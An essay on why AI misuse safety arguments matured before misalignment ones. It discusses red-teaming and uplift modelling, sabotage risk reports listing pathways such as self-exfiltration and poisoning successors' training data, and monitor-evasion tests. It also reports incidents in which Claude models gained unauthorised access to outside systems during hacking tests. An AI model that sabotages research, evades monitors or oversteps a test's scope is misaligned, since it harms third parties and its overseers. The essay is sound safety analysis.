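# Why safety arguments about AI misuse matured before those about misalignment: difficulty or incentives

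## What the two kinds of safety argument are, and how far each has come

Companies that build the most capable AI models now publish arguments that those models are safe enough to release or use. Some of these arguments concern misuse, which means a person deliberately using a model to cause harm. Examples include having a chatbot write letters that impersonate a pensioner's bank, or seeking its help to make a biological weapon. Other arguments concern misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims or taking actions that its developer did not intend. In a mild case, a coding assistant asked to fix a failing test deletes the test instead. In the severe cases that worry researchers, a model would tamper with safety experiments or copy itself out of its developer's computers.

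Safety arguments about misuse are more mature than those about misalignment. Judging the size of this gap takes some care, partly because the best documents on each side are of different kinds.

Both kinds of argument aim at a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated setting. A railway company that wants to open a new line, for example, might list the ways two trains could collide, then give evidence that the signals, brakes and staff drills make each of them unlikely on that line and at those speeds. A good safety case gives its readers assurance, meaning justified confidence that a risk is low. The gap between arguments about misuse and arguments about misalignment is a gap in assurance, not necessarily in the risks themselves. A model may behave well even though its developer has only a thin argument about misalignment,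 and a developer with a good argument about misuse may have forgotten to turn on a safeguard.

Safeguards are measures that stop users from getting harmful help from a model. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds classifiers (smaller models that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones), checks accounts and bans some of them. A company's safeguards team builds and runs these protections, while its alignment team studies how to make models act as intended and how to tell whether they do.

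### A misuse case, step by step

By early 2025, companies were running large red-teaming exercises, in which they pay or ask people to try to defeat a protection to measure how well it holds. But knowing how many hours an expert needed to break through was not enough to decide whether to release the model. Researchers from the nonprofit Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body that tests advanced models) and elsewhere tried to supply the missing steps in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). The paper follows an imaginary developer from its test results to a decision.

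Without safeguards, the developer's assistant could give real help to someone planning large-scale harm, so the developer cannot argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. It has to argue that the safeguards keep the expected harm added by the assistant within a stated limit, which could be measured in deaths a year or in money.

The attacker in the example is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. These cut-offs are rough, but they let a developer test its safeguards by hiring people who are better than the novice at getting round them.

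Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that together cover the path to the harm. Red-teamers then try to get the requests answered. They may reword a request, split it into parts, start with whichever looks easiest, or search for a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help it ought to refuse. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as the unprotected model would have given). This produces a curve for each red-teamer showing requests fulfilled against time spent. Where possible, Clymer and colleagues make the test harder for the developer to pass. The hired red-teamers earn bonuses for succeeding and hold no shares in the company. When one of them does something that would have got a real user banned, the developer lets the work continue but adds to that person's recorded time, using figures from a separate team whose job is to get round the identity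 checks.

The developer then feeds the curves into an "uplift model", which turns effort into expected harm. Its inputs come from three places:

- Experts on the threat estimate the number of attempts a year, $a$; the average damage from a successful attempt, $D$; how long attackers keep trying, as a probability density $f_T(t)$; and the chance of success after time $t$ with no AI assistant at all, $p_{\text{none}}(t)$.
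- Tests of the unprotected model yield the chance of success after time $t$ with its full help, $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$, and the rate $Q$ at which a novice gets through hazardous requests.
- The red team's curves give $E(r)$, the time it takes to get $r$ requests past the safeguards.

Expected annual harm, with or without an assistant, has the form

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt.$$

That is the number of attempts, times the damage from each success, times the chance of success averaged over how long people persist. The safeguards enter through one substitution:

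$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q).$$

A user of the protected assistant makes the same progress as a user of the unprotected one, but is delayed by the time it takes to evade the safeguards. Suppose, using invented figures, that a novice gets ten requests a day answered by the unprotected assistant and has an even chance of success after 300 of them, on day 30. If the red team needed 60 days to get 300 requests past the safeguards, the even chance moves to day 90, and many attackers will have given up by then. The assistant's contribution to risk is $R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$, which the developer compares with its limit.

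Safeguards that hold on release day may fail later, when far more people are looking for holes. The imaginary developer keeps its red team working after release and promises to repair the safeguards, or restrict access, within one month of seeing that risk is on course to pass the limit. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated many deployments in which a universal jailbreak, one that works on any question, suddenly appears and defeats the safeguards completely. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the limit, two months longer than the promised response time, because a novice with an unrestricted assistant still has to do the work.

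Both figures are illustrative. The paper calls the month arbitrary and describes the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. In its tree of claims for the whole argument, the evidence under several branches is "expert assessment". The method also suits slow harms that take many requests. A month's grace is useless against an attack that needs a handful of answers or a few days, and the paper leaves that problem open.

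One branch of the tree is about misalignment. Red-team results are informative only if the model behaves in the test as it will with the public. Clymer and colleagues defended that premise partly by arguing that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. So even a misuse case needs a little assurance about misalignment. Still, the case ends with a quantitative estimate of risk and a rule for how to act on it. UK AISI considers the link from red-team results to that estimate the paper's key contribution, which seems right.

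### The pilot sabotage report

The nearest equivalent for misalignment came five months later, on 28 October 2025, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on Claude Opus 4, a model it had released in May. The report covered only what Anthropic (2025) called sabotage, meaning misaligned autonomous actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It did not cover flattering users or rigging coding tests, which are also misalignment in the ordinary sense.

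Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) deliberately avoided the term "safety case" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They explained that it might imply they had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance, whereas they were describing the level of risk they found. Bowman (2025) did use the term in the title of a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, but said there that in neighbouring fields it suggests rigorous methods based on decades of statistics about failure rates, which AI safety lacks. He thought the weaker term, "risk report", was accurate.

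The document runs to about 60 pages and took about six months. It opens with three general claims about Opus 4. The model is unreliable at complex tasks that need more than tens of minutes of independent work. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or the evidence of its actions, even when instructed to. It is also unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations. Anthropic supported these claims with tests. In one, SHADE-Arena, the model must complete an innocent task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the harmful one. When allowed to reason at length in writing, Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the side task.

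General claims were not enough by themselves, so the authors also worked through nine pathways to catastrophe. Opus 4 might

- do slightly poor work across safety research in general
- sabotage a few well-chosen safety experiments
- plant security holes in code for later models to use
- poison the training data of its successors
- leak company secrets
- copy itself out and run independently
- keep an unauthorised copy of itself running inside Anthropic
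- sabotage research at other AI developers
- corrupt decisions within a major government

None of these is a catastrophe in itself. Each is an earlier event that most routes to catastrophe would probably have to pass through.

For each pathway, Anthropic graded how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the misbehaviour would be, then rated each protection against it as strong, moderate or weak. Doing poor work on safety research in general would be easy, but the model would have to do it very often, so its apparent lack of any lasting bad goal counts as a strong protection. Monitoring counts as weak because it might well miss work that is merely mediocre. Leaking secrets, by contrast, would take only one simple act. In a small test, the model came across documents exposing severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI company, and it leaked nothing in ten runs of each of 11 scenarios.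 Anthropic still named leaks as the pathway it could least rule out, but added that this pathway was also the furthest from direct catastrophe.

They concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. They gave no figure because they did not think anyone understood the pathways well enough to reach consensus on a precise probability.

Two groups reviewed the report. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team saw the same information and wrote a critique that disputed some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. The outside reviewer was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that, according to Bowman, had no financial relationship with Anthropic. METR saw the unredacted text, sent written questions and interviewed staff. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed outright with the claim about unreliability and "mostly" with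 the claims about concealment and goals. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 and 9, because Anthropic had dealt with many of them. The main remaining disagreement was over what METR called "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, where a model might act on a bad motive without writing it down, so monitors that read its written reasoning would find nothing. METR thought this unlikely in Opus 4 and agreed that the risk was low.

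### Five tests

| | Misuse: Clymer and colleagues | Misalignment: Anthropic's pilot report |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit threat model | Yes. One pathway and one type of attacker, with a budget and a minimum effort | Yes. Nine pathways, graded by frequency and difficulty |
| Measurable central claim | Yes. Added expected harm stays under a limit | Partly. Tests support the sub-claims, but "very low" has no unit |
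| Numerical risk estimate | A formula and example settings, with no real product behind them | None |
| Outside review | Does not arise, since the developer is imaginary | Yes, by METR, with access to nonpublic evidence |
| Use in deciding a release | None directly, though real companies had begun to treat such safeguards as a condition of release | None. Anthropic described the report as not "load-bearing" under its policy |

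The comparison is a little unfair to both sides. Clymer and colleagues could choose their numbers, while Anthropic had to describe its actual monitoring, including file permissions. Bowman said that working with a real deployment had drastically changed his team's focus after two years of more speculative exercises. The misalignment document is stronger on outside review.

Misuse arguments were not the first to have a template, either. Clymer and colleagues cite earlier sketches, from 2024 and January 2025, of safety cases meant to show that a model is not "scheming" or that its developer could contain it if it were. The two kinds of argument therefore barely differ in whether a structured version exists on paper. They differ in the second and third rows of the table, where the misuse argument ends in a quantity that can be compared with a limit and the misalignment argument ends in a qualitative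 judgment. They also differ in the last row, which concerns real releases.

### From the first required safeguards to late 2026

Until May 2025, AI companies defended their releases by saying that the models lacked dangerous capabilities. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes how this changed over that summer. Anthropic was the first to change its argument, with Opus 4 in May, followed by OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August. xAI released Grok 4 in July and announced in August that the model needed safeguards. All four companies said that their strongest models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to create biological weapons, and that release was acceptable because of safeguards.

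Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the blog AI Lab Watch, did not think the new arguments were complete. He thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable outline and decent evidence that their safeguards were fairly robust, but "not a full valid safety case", and that the other two companies had shown much less. More generally, he complained that outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards were always on, and that safeguards on a company's own servers do nothing once somebody has stolen the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A full misuse argument therefore also needs a security argument, and he found the companies' security claims either missing or mostly doubtful.

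This is the most serious reason to doubt that the gap is real. If the best misuse argument in the industry fell short of a safety case, perhaps neither kind of argument is mature. But on misalignment, Stein-Perlman found mainly plans. Anthropic's policy, for example, committed the company to making an "affirmative case" about misaligned goals once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, but gave little detail about what the case would contain. So in August 2025 there was still a gap between a partial argument about misuse and a commitment to develop one about misalignment, though it was smaller than the word "mature" suggests.

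His question about whether the safeguards were always on took a year to answer. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had not been working on the platforms where contractors chat with its models to supply human feedback. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the lapse lasted from May 2025, the month Anthropic first declared such safeguards necessary, to April 2026. It covered about 50,000 vetted contractors and 133 million conversations. An internal flag intended only for staff had switched off both blocking and logging, so the conversations never reached any monitoring system. Anthropic later had one of its models search them and found 1,197 suspicious transcripts but no clear malicious use.

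As far as anyone knows, nobody came to harm, but the assurance was wrong for eleven months. The example safety case covers this risk in its last main claim, that safeguards will stay in place. It supports the claim with the developer's own procedures and the judgement that outsiders are unlikely to be able to remove the safeguards. At Anthropic, the safeguards were not in place even though no outsider had removed them. The company afterwards also worsened its rating for ordinary chemical and biological misuse, a change that *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, described as a quiet retroactive downgrade.

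On the misalignment side, Bowman said that by November 2025 Anthropic had committed to producing a report like the pilot for every model that advances the frontier. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 and again rated the risk very low but not negligible. METR reviewed both the 11 February version and a revised one it received on 3 March. Its main doubt, given in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), was about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, which weakens the test as evidence. A footnote in the pilot report had already mentioned warning signs of evaluation awareness in two newer models that the pilot did not cover.

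Also in February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered the whole company for the first time, with sabotage as its first threat model. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described the new policy behind it, which calls for a report every three to six months and sets public outside review as a goal. He read the policy as a plan that Anthropic could change whenever it liked. The practice spread a little beyond one company that spring with a pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which the evaluators themselves assessed misalignment risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

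Anthropic's ratings of alignment risk then began to rise. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview put the risk at very low, but higher than for previous models. The summary of a document released with Claude Mythos 5 in June put the risk at "low", but Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match a later section. By August, Anthropic had raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) linked the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

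Those incidents were the first well-documented cases in which the behaviour of Claude models seriously weakened the argument, and they also caused some harm to third parties. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the four by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a batch containing the fourth. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. UK AISI reported a separate case on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions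 outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately switched on internet access in that case.

### Whether the later reports have narrowed the gap

Misalignment arguments are now much closer in form to misuse arguments. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* rests its misalignment section on eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Claim 7 is that the list of threats is sufficient. A section on limitations lists ways the claims could be wrong, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A reader who disagrees can now say which claim they reject, which was harder with the pilot report. The risk rating has also worsened in response to bad evidence, which is some reason to take it seriously.

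The August conclusions still use words such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" instead of numbers. A reader cannot calculate how many times greater the risk became when the rating rose from "very low" to "low", as one could by comparing two outputs of an uplift model. Most of the evidence that changed the rating came from accidents during tests of something else. Anthropic's alignment assessments had not led it to expect these accidents.

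Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, which was less access than METR had to the pilot a year earlier, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. A heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarized the verdict as METR questioning the method and affirming that risk is low. METR did get extensive nonpublic data for a neighbouring section, on AI that speeds up AI research. In its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed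 that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Both kinds of argument now appear together in model releases. In the summary of its release document for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it was releasing the model with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, and that it now assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low. In that summary, the biological judgement determines which protections the model ships with, while no comparable protection depends on the alignment judgement.

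The gap has narrowed partly because the misuse arguments turned out to be weaker than they looked. Reviewing the November 2026 release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's assessments at the margin remain "a function of vibes" in every risk category. He tentatively agreed that misalignment risk was still low, and he also agreed that the model had not reached the next biological threshold. Anthropic had plenty of figures on biological risk. For example, graders estimated that reproducing the test teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But Mowshowitz complained that nobody had said how high the figure would have to be to cross the threshold, which Clymer and colleagues had designed their uplift model to answer.

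## What it means to explain the gap by difficulty or by incentives

The difficulty and incentive explanations differ on what would have happened if companies, governments and funders had given both kinds of argument the same number of capable people and the same amount of money and computing time, starting in the same year. The difficulty explanation implies that misuse arguments would still have matured first, while the incentive explanation implies that the gap would mostly have disappeared. Two people can therefore agree on every date in the record and still disagree about what caused the gap.

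The truth could lie between these claims. Equal effort might have halved the gap, in which case misuse arguments would still have matured first, even though much of their lead was due to unequal effort. The incentive explanation also requires that commercial, legal or organisational pressure caused the difference in effort. Alignment researchers might, for example, have had plenty of staff and money but mostly preferred theory to writing safety cases. Equal effort on safety cases might then have closed the gap, but customers and regulators would not have caused the difference in effort.

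### Solving, proving and specifying

A problem can be hard to solve, but it can also be hard to prove that it has been solved or to specify what would count as a solution. For misuse, Clymer and colleagues addressed these difficulties with safeguards, red-teaming and a limit on added expected harm, respectively. For misalignment, all three steps are open to dispute, and one can succeed without the others.

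A model's alignment can improve while becoming harder to prove. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released. But it gave less weight than before to one of its main arguments, that earlier models trained in similar ways had shown no sign of dangerous goals in wide use. Experience with those models was a poorer guide because capability had jumped more than between previous releases. Anthropic had also tried to train misaligned models on purpose, and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily make a model coherently or subtly misaligned. But it had used much weaker models, which limited its confidence that the finding would apply to Mythos Preview.

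A footnote to the February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates the trouble with specification. Anthropic argued that its training tasks were generally too narrow to teach the model to seek power, but admitted that it knew of no satisfactory definition of "narrow". Instead, it gave the training code to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, and had it score each task from 0 to 100 for how likely the task was to encourage power-seeking or very broad goals. No task scored above 18, excluding a few where the grader failed to run. The approach was reasonable, but a score of 18 means little without a threshold for what is too high.

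The gap is in assurance, so the most relevant difficulties are those of proof and specification. A developer that had not solved alignment could in principle still write a mature report, with good evidence and clear thresholds, concluding that its model was too risky to use. Showing that alignment is hard is therefore not enough to establish the difficulty explanation.

### A model with invented numbers

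A very simple model helps to show what the two sides are dividing up. Let the maturity of a kind of safety argument be

$$M = \frac{E \times K}{D},$$

where $E$ is the effort people have put in, $K$ is inherited know-how (methods and experience taken over from older fields) and $D$ is difficulty. Comparing misuse ($u$) with misalignment ($a$) gives

$$\frac{M_u}{M_a} = \frac{E_u}{E_a} \times \frac{K_u}{K_a} \times \frac{D_a}{D_u}.$$

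Suppose, with invented figures, that misuse arguments are 6 times as mature, have had 2 times the effort and started with 1.5 times the know-how. Misalignment must then be twice as difficult, since $6 = 2 \times 1.5 \times 2$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes it possible to speak of shares:

$$\ln 6 = \ln 2 + \ln 1.5 + \ln 2 \quad\text{or}\quad 1.79 \approx 0.69 + 0.41 + 0.69.$$

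Effort accounts for about 39% of the gap, know-how for 23% and difficulty for 39%.

Even in this simple case, the answer depends on how we classify inherited know-how. Difficulty explains 61% of the gap if we count that know-how as part of what makes misuse the easier problem, but the 61% goes to incentives if we count it as one more advantage of circumstance.

Nobody in the example measured difficulty, either. It is whatever remains after the other quantities are accounted for, so any error in them changes it. If misuse had received 3 times the effort, relative difficulty would fall from 2 to 1.33, and its share of the gap from 39% to 16%. The least reliable figure is the one that makes misuse arguments 6 times as mature as misalignment arguments, because maturity has no unit of measurement.

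### When effort and difficulty affect each other

Better measurements would not fully rescue the split, because the model treats effort and difficulty as separate causes and they probably aren't.

People may put more effort into easier problems, because researchers like to make progress and managers like projects that finish. Suppose effort is inversely proportional to difficulty, so that a problem half as hard attracts twice the effort. The invented figures fit this assumption exactly. In that case difficulty also caused the twofold difference in effort, so it actually accounts for 77% of the gap, and commercial pressure need not have played any part.

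Effort may also make a problem easier. Clymer and colleagues' method for turning red-team results into a risk estimate took work to develop, and any company can now use it. If the two problems began equally hard and each became easier in proportion to the effort spent on it, the same figures would still fit, but effort would account for the 77%.

| What happened (invented figures) | Share due to effort | Share due to know-how | Share due to difficulty | Maturity ratio had effort been equal |
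|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and difficulty are independent | 39% | 23% | 39% | 3 |
| Effort followed tractability | 0% | 23% | 77% | 3 |
| Effort made the problem easier | 77% | 23% | 0% | 1.5 |

All three histories would produce the same record of effort, know-how and maturity. They differ in why effort was unequal, or in what equal effort would have achieved, and we can't learn either from a count of staff or papers in a single year. Knowing whether effort rose before or after the problem became easier would help distinguish them, but an event that changed effort for reasons unrelated to difficulty would be better evidence.

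### If the need came first

A third possible explanation is that companies needed a full misuse argument before they needed a full misalignment argument. The other two explanations assume that they needed both at the same time. A model that is poor at acting alone can still help someone make a weapon, because the person supplies the goal, the physical work and the persistence. To do grave harm by itself, a model would have to carry out long plans reliably and keep them hidden. As long as models couldn't do this, a developer could answer worries about misalignment by pointing to that inability, and had little reason to build a more elaborate argument.

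If the gap came from the order in which models gained abilities, imagining a world of equal effort would make it look like a result of incentives, because effort went where companies needed it. But different customers or laws would not have changed that order. The gap would be a delay, and a fair comparison would look at each kind of argument the same length of time after "the model is too weak" stopped being a good answer.

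Between May and August 2025, the four companies that Stein-Perlman followed stopped arguing that their models were too weak to help with biological misuse. By June 2026, Anthropic was releasing one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a few trusted partners. This arrangement would be pointless if the underlying model were too weak to help with such tasks.

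Misalignment has no such clear date. Two of the three general claims in the October 2025 pilot report were about what Opus 4 could not do. Anthropic explained that its policy did not require the report because the model had not reached the necessary level of skill at AI research. The company was practising for later models. METR also had little concern about misaligned reasoning that Opus 4 did not write out, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.

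Anthropic expected this answer to stop working. In a statement quoted by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, it said it had committed to further sabotage reports when it released Claude Opus 4.5, and that it already knew then that future models would come close to the threshold. Anthropic wrote the first of these reports, on Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so that compliance with its policy would no longer depend on a difficult and subjective judgement of the model's abilities. But it still based its argument on the model's limitations, saying that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding dangerous goals from the company's tests, and that it had limited ability to reason without leaving readable traces or to carry out complex long-term plans.

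Two months later, Mythos Preview was working as an autonomous agent across the company. It had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions under consideration, so Anthropic could not rule out any of the pathways solely by citing limits on what the model had permission or means to do. The company still believed that the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. But an argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous requires tests that the model can fail, and those began to run out. In August, Axios quoted Anthropic as saying it was less confident than before in an assessment of an unreleased "Model 2", because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in capability.

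The habit has continued despite these warnings, at least for a related risk. In the summary of its release document for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low because the model remained well below the level of the company's human researchers and engineers. On misalignment itself, a post from Redwood Research argued that today's alignment assessments are not critical, because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe even before anyone looks at the assessments.

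In mid-2025, companies stopped relying on the argument that their models were too weak to enable biological misuse, while Anthropic was still relying in part on its models' weakness for misalignment about a year later. The third explanation requires this order, but the dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because each company decides when to stop making the argument. A company can stop early if it has classifiers ready, but has a strong reason to continue if it has no good replacement argument. The late date for misalignment could therefore be a result of the gap rather than a cause of it, and the evidence for that date comes almost entirely from one company.

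The gap also seems to be more than a delay. Clymer and colleagues' example appeared at about the time companies first needed a misuse argument. The pilot sabotage report came before Anthropic's policy required one, yet it still produced no numerical estimate. The order in which companies needed the two kinds of argument seems to explain fairly well why they began relying on misuse arguments when they did, but less well why the two kinds differ in form.

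### How economists have separated the same causes

Economists who study innovation face the same puzzle in medicine, where a disease may lack a good treatment because the biology is hard or because nobody would make money from one.

Nelson (2003), in *On the uneven evolution of human know-how*, asked why computing and parts of medicine had advanced so much while teaching and management had barely improved. He accepted that money was part of the answer, since drug companies neglect some tropical diseases because the sufferers are poor. But many wants remain unmet even though anyone who could meet them would profit. For example, doctors had found cures for Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but not for breast or prostate cancer.

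Nelson tentatively answered that know-how grows where people can experiment. They need to vary one thing, get a clear and reliable result, and trust that the result will hold outside the laboratory. Physicians learned that lime juice prevents scurvy long before anyone discovered vitamins, because the instruction to drink lime juice is hard to get badly wrong. By contrast, a teaching method that succeeds in one school often fails in the next, and the failure may take years to detect.

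Nelson compared cases and offered no numerical estimate, so his method cannot be used to measure how much of a gap is due to difficulty. It does allow difficulty to be assessed directly, rather than inferred from whatever other explanations leave over. An observer could rate how fast, sharp and transferable the tests are for each kind of AI risk, ideally before looking at which arguments had matured. Nelson's account also describes how difficulty and effort affect each other. He thought it a poor bet to spend heavily on improving practice where understanding was weak, and a funder who takes that advice directs effort toward more tractable problems. He also thought that people may have to change a practice before anyone can experiment on it, so effort can reduce difficulty.

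To measure the effect of incentives alone, rewards must change for reasons unrelated to the science. Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), found three such changes in American vaccine policy. In 1986 the government created a fund that protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to pay for flu vaccination. All three changes were meant to increase vaccination with existing products, but they also made it more profitable to develop new vaccines against six diseases or groups of diseases.

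Finkelstein compared these six with 26 others that the policies had not affected, using records of new clinical trials from 1983 to 1999. The equation was

$$N_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta A_{it} + \varepsilon_{it},$$

where $N_{it}$ is the number of new trials for disease $i$ in year $t$, and $A_{it}$ is 1 once a policy is in force for that disease and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs lasting differences between diseases, $\gamma_t$ absorbs whatever changed for all vaccines in a given year, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is what remains unexplained. That leaves $\beta$ as the effect of the policy. It came out at 1.2 to 1.3 extra trials a year per disease, against an earlier average of about 0.5, which Finkelstein describes as a 2.5-fold increase.

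Money did bring more effort to the six diseases, and the increase doesn't seem to have come from their becoming easier to work on. Finkelstein found no rise in trials before the policies took effect, and the estimate barely changed when the comparison group included only nine diseases that the Institute of Medicine had judged technologically promising. But Finkelstein could detect no effect on the earlier stages of research, measured by new animal trials and successful patent applications, although the data on those stages were poorer. The working-paper version, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, interprets the response as the commercialisation of existing technology. If AI safety works similarly, commercial pressure would quickly produce more red-teaming and longer reports where a method already exists, but would do much less to produce a missing method.

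Cancer research offers a closer parallel, because the difficulty of proof itself reduces effort. A company usually has to show that its drug makes patients live longer, which takes much longer when patients already live a long time. Budish, Roin and Williams (2013), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, give the example of two prostate cancer trials. A private firm funded a 3-year trial in advanced disease, and the National Cancer Institute, a public body, funded an 18-year trial in early disease. Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, they found that a 10-percentage-point higher five-year survival rate was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

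This figure alone can't distinguish incentives from difficulty, since early cancers might just offer fewer scientific opportunities. But for leukaemias and lymphomas, American regulators accept blood-cell counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug works, so companies don't have to wait for survival data. At a given survival rate, these blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers, and among them longer survival was not associated with fewer trials. If the reason were that blood cancers are easier to treat in general, they should also have had more trials where patients die quickly and the substitute measures save little time, but there the numbers of trials were similar.

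Budish and colleagues also found that the number of privately funded trials fell more steeply than the number of publicly funded ones as survival time increased, which suggests that private incentives worsened the bias towards quick results.

In the simple model above, the shortage of trials in early cancer would show up as low effort. But the shortage arose because proving that a treatment worked took a long time, and an accepted measure that gave quicker results removed much of it. AI safety work may be similarly hard to classify neatly under difficulty or incentives. A quick measure must also be valid. Budish and colleagues mention a protein whose level tracks the extent of prostate cancer, though nobody knew whether a drug that lowered it would help patients live longer. Evaluation awareness creates a similar risk that misalignment tests are not valid measures.

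Finkelstein's design would give the cleanest answer about the gap, but it is hard to use here. It needs an outside event that raised the reward for one kind of safety argument but not the other, and that was not itself a response to a technical change. The companies' shift to relying on biological safeguards in 2025 fails the last condition, because rising model capability prompted it. There are also only two problems to compare, misuse and misalignment, while Finkelstein had 32 diseases. Splitting them into fraud, biological weapons, hidden goals and so on would help a little.

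The cancer comparisons are easier to adapt. One could compare misalignment problems that can be measured quickly with those that can't. Reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task by a route its designers did not intend, is fairly easy to count in coding tests, while a goal that a model conceals for months is not. If arguments about reward hacking have matured faster within the same alignment teams, that would be some evidence that difficulty of proof matters, though not decisive evidence, because customers who pay for working code also care about reward hacking. A better comparison would use a misalignment problem that is easy to measure but that customers don't care about.

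Comparing sponsors looks like the most practical method. If commercial pressure produced the gap, companies' work should lean towards misuse more than the work of universities, nonprofits and government institutes does. Anyone with publication and staffing records sorted by funder could check this. The main complication is that outsiders rarely have access to user conversations, account records or companies' classifiers. This would steer them away from studying misuse whatever their incentives.

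## The argument that misuse is the easier problem

Stein-Perlman found large holes in the companies' misuse arguments in August 2025, but he also thought the companies had been working on the easier problem. He meant misuse through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on its developer's computers. He explained in a footnote that he wasn't very worried about this, partly because he considered it a smallish risk compared with some others. He also argued that a company only has to avoid giving attackers more help than they could get from stolen models, models with weak safeguards, or open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), and that developers largely know how to do this. He thought everyone would notice serious misuse before it became catastrophic, so companies could then stop offering their models widely.

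The size of the risk and the help available elsewhere only lower the standard that safeguards have to meet. If anything, they are reasons to put less effort into misuse. The claims about know-how and about stopping in time do concern difficulty, and researchers at Google DeepMind supplied much of the technical detail behind them: Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the company's plans for misuse and misalignment side by side. The full argument has four premises:

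1. In misuse, the opponent is a person with limited access to the model. In misalignment, the opponent is the model, which may recognise a test and adapt to it.
2. Developers can list dangerous topics and recognise them in text. Nobody can list misaligned conduct in advance.
3. If paid testers fail to break a safeguard, that is evidence of its strength. If testers fail to find misalignment, that is only weak evidence of its absence.
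4. A company can restrict access when its safeguards fail. A misaligned model can do harm inside the company before release.

### A person outside or the model itself

Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse from misalignment by whether the user or the AI system has the bad intent. This difference affects how much a test can show. A red team attacking a company's safeguards sends requests and reads the replies, as a real attacker would. The developer can also give the team advantages that real attackers lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a looser threshold for blocking, so that the results are conservative. Real attackers take no part in the test, so they cannot distort its results.

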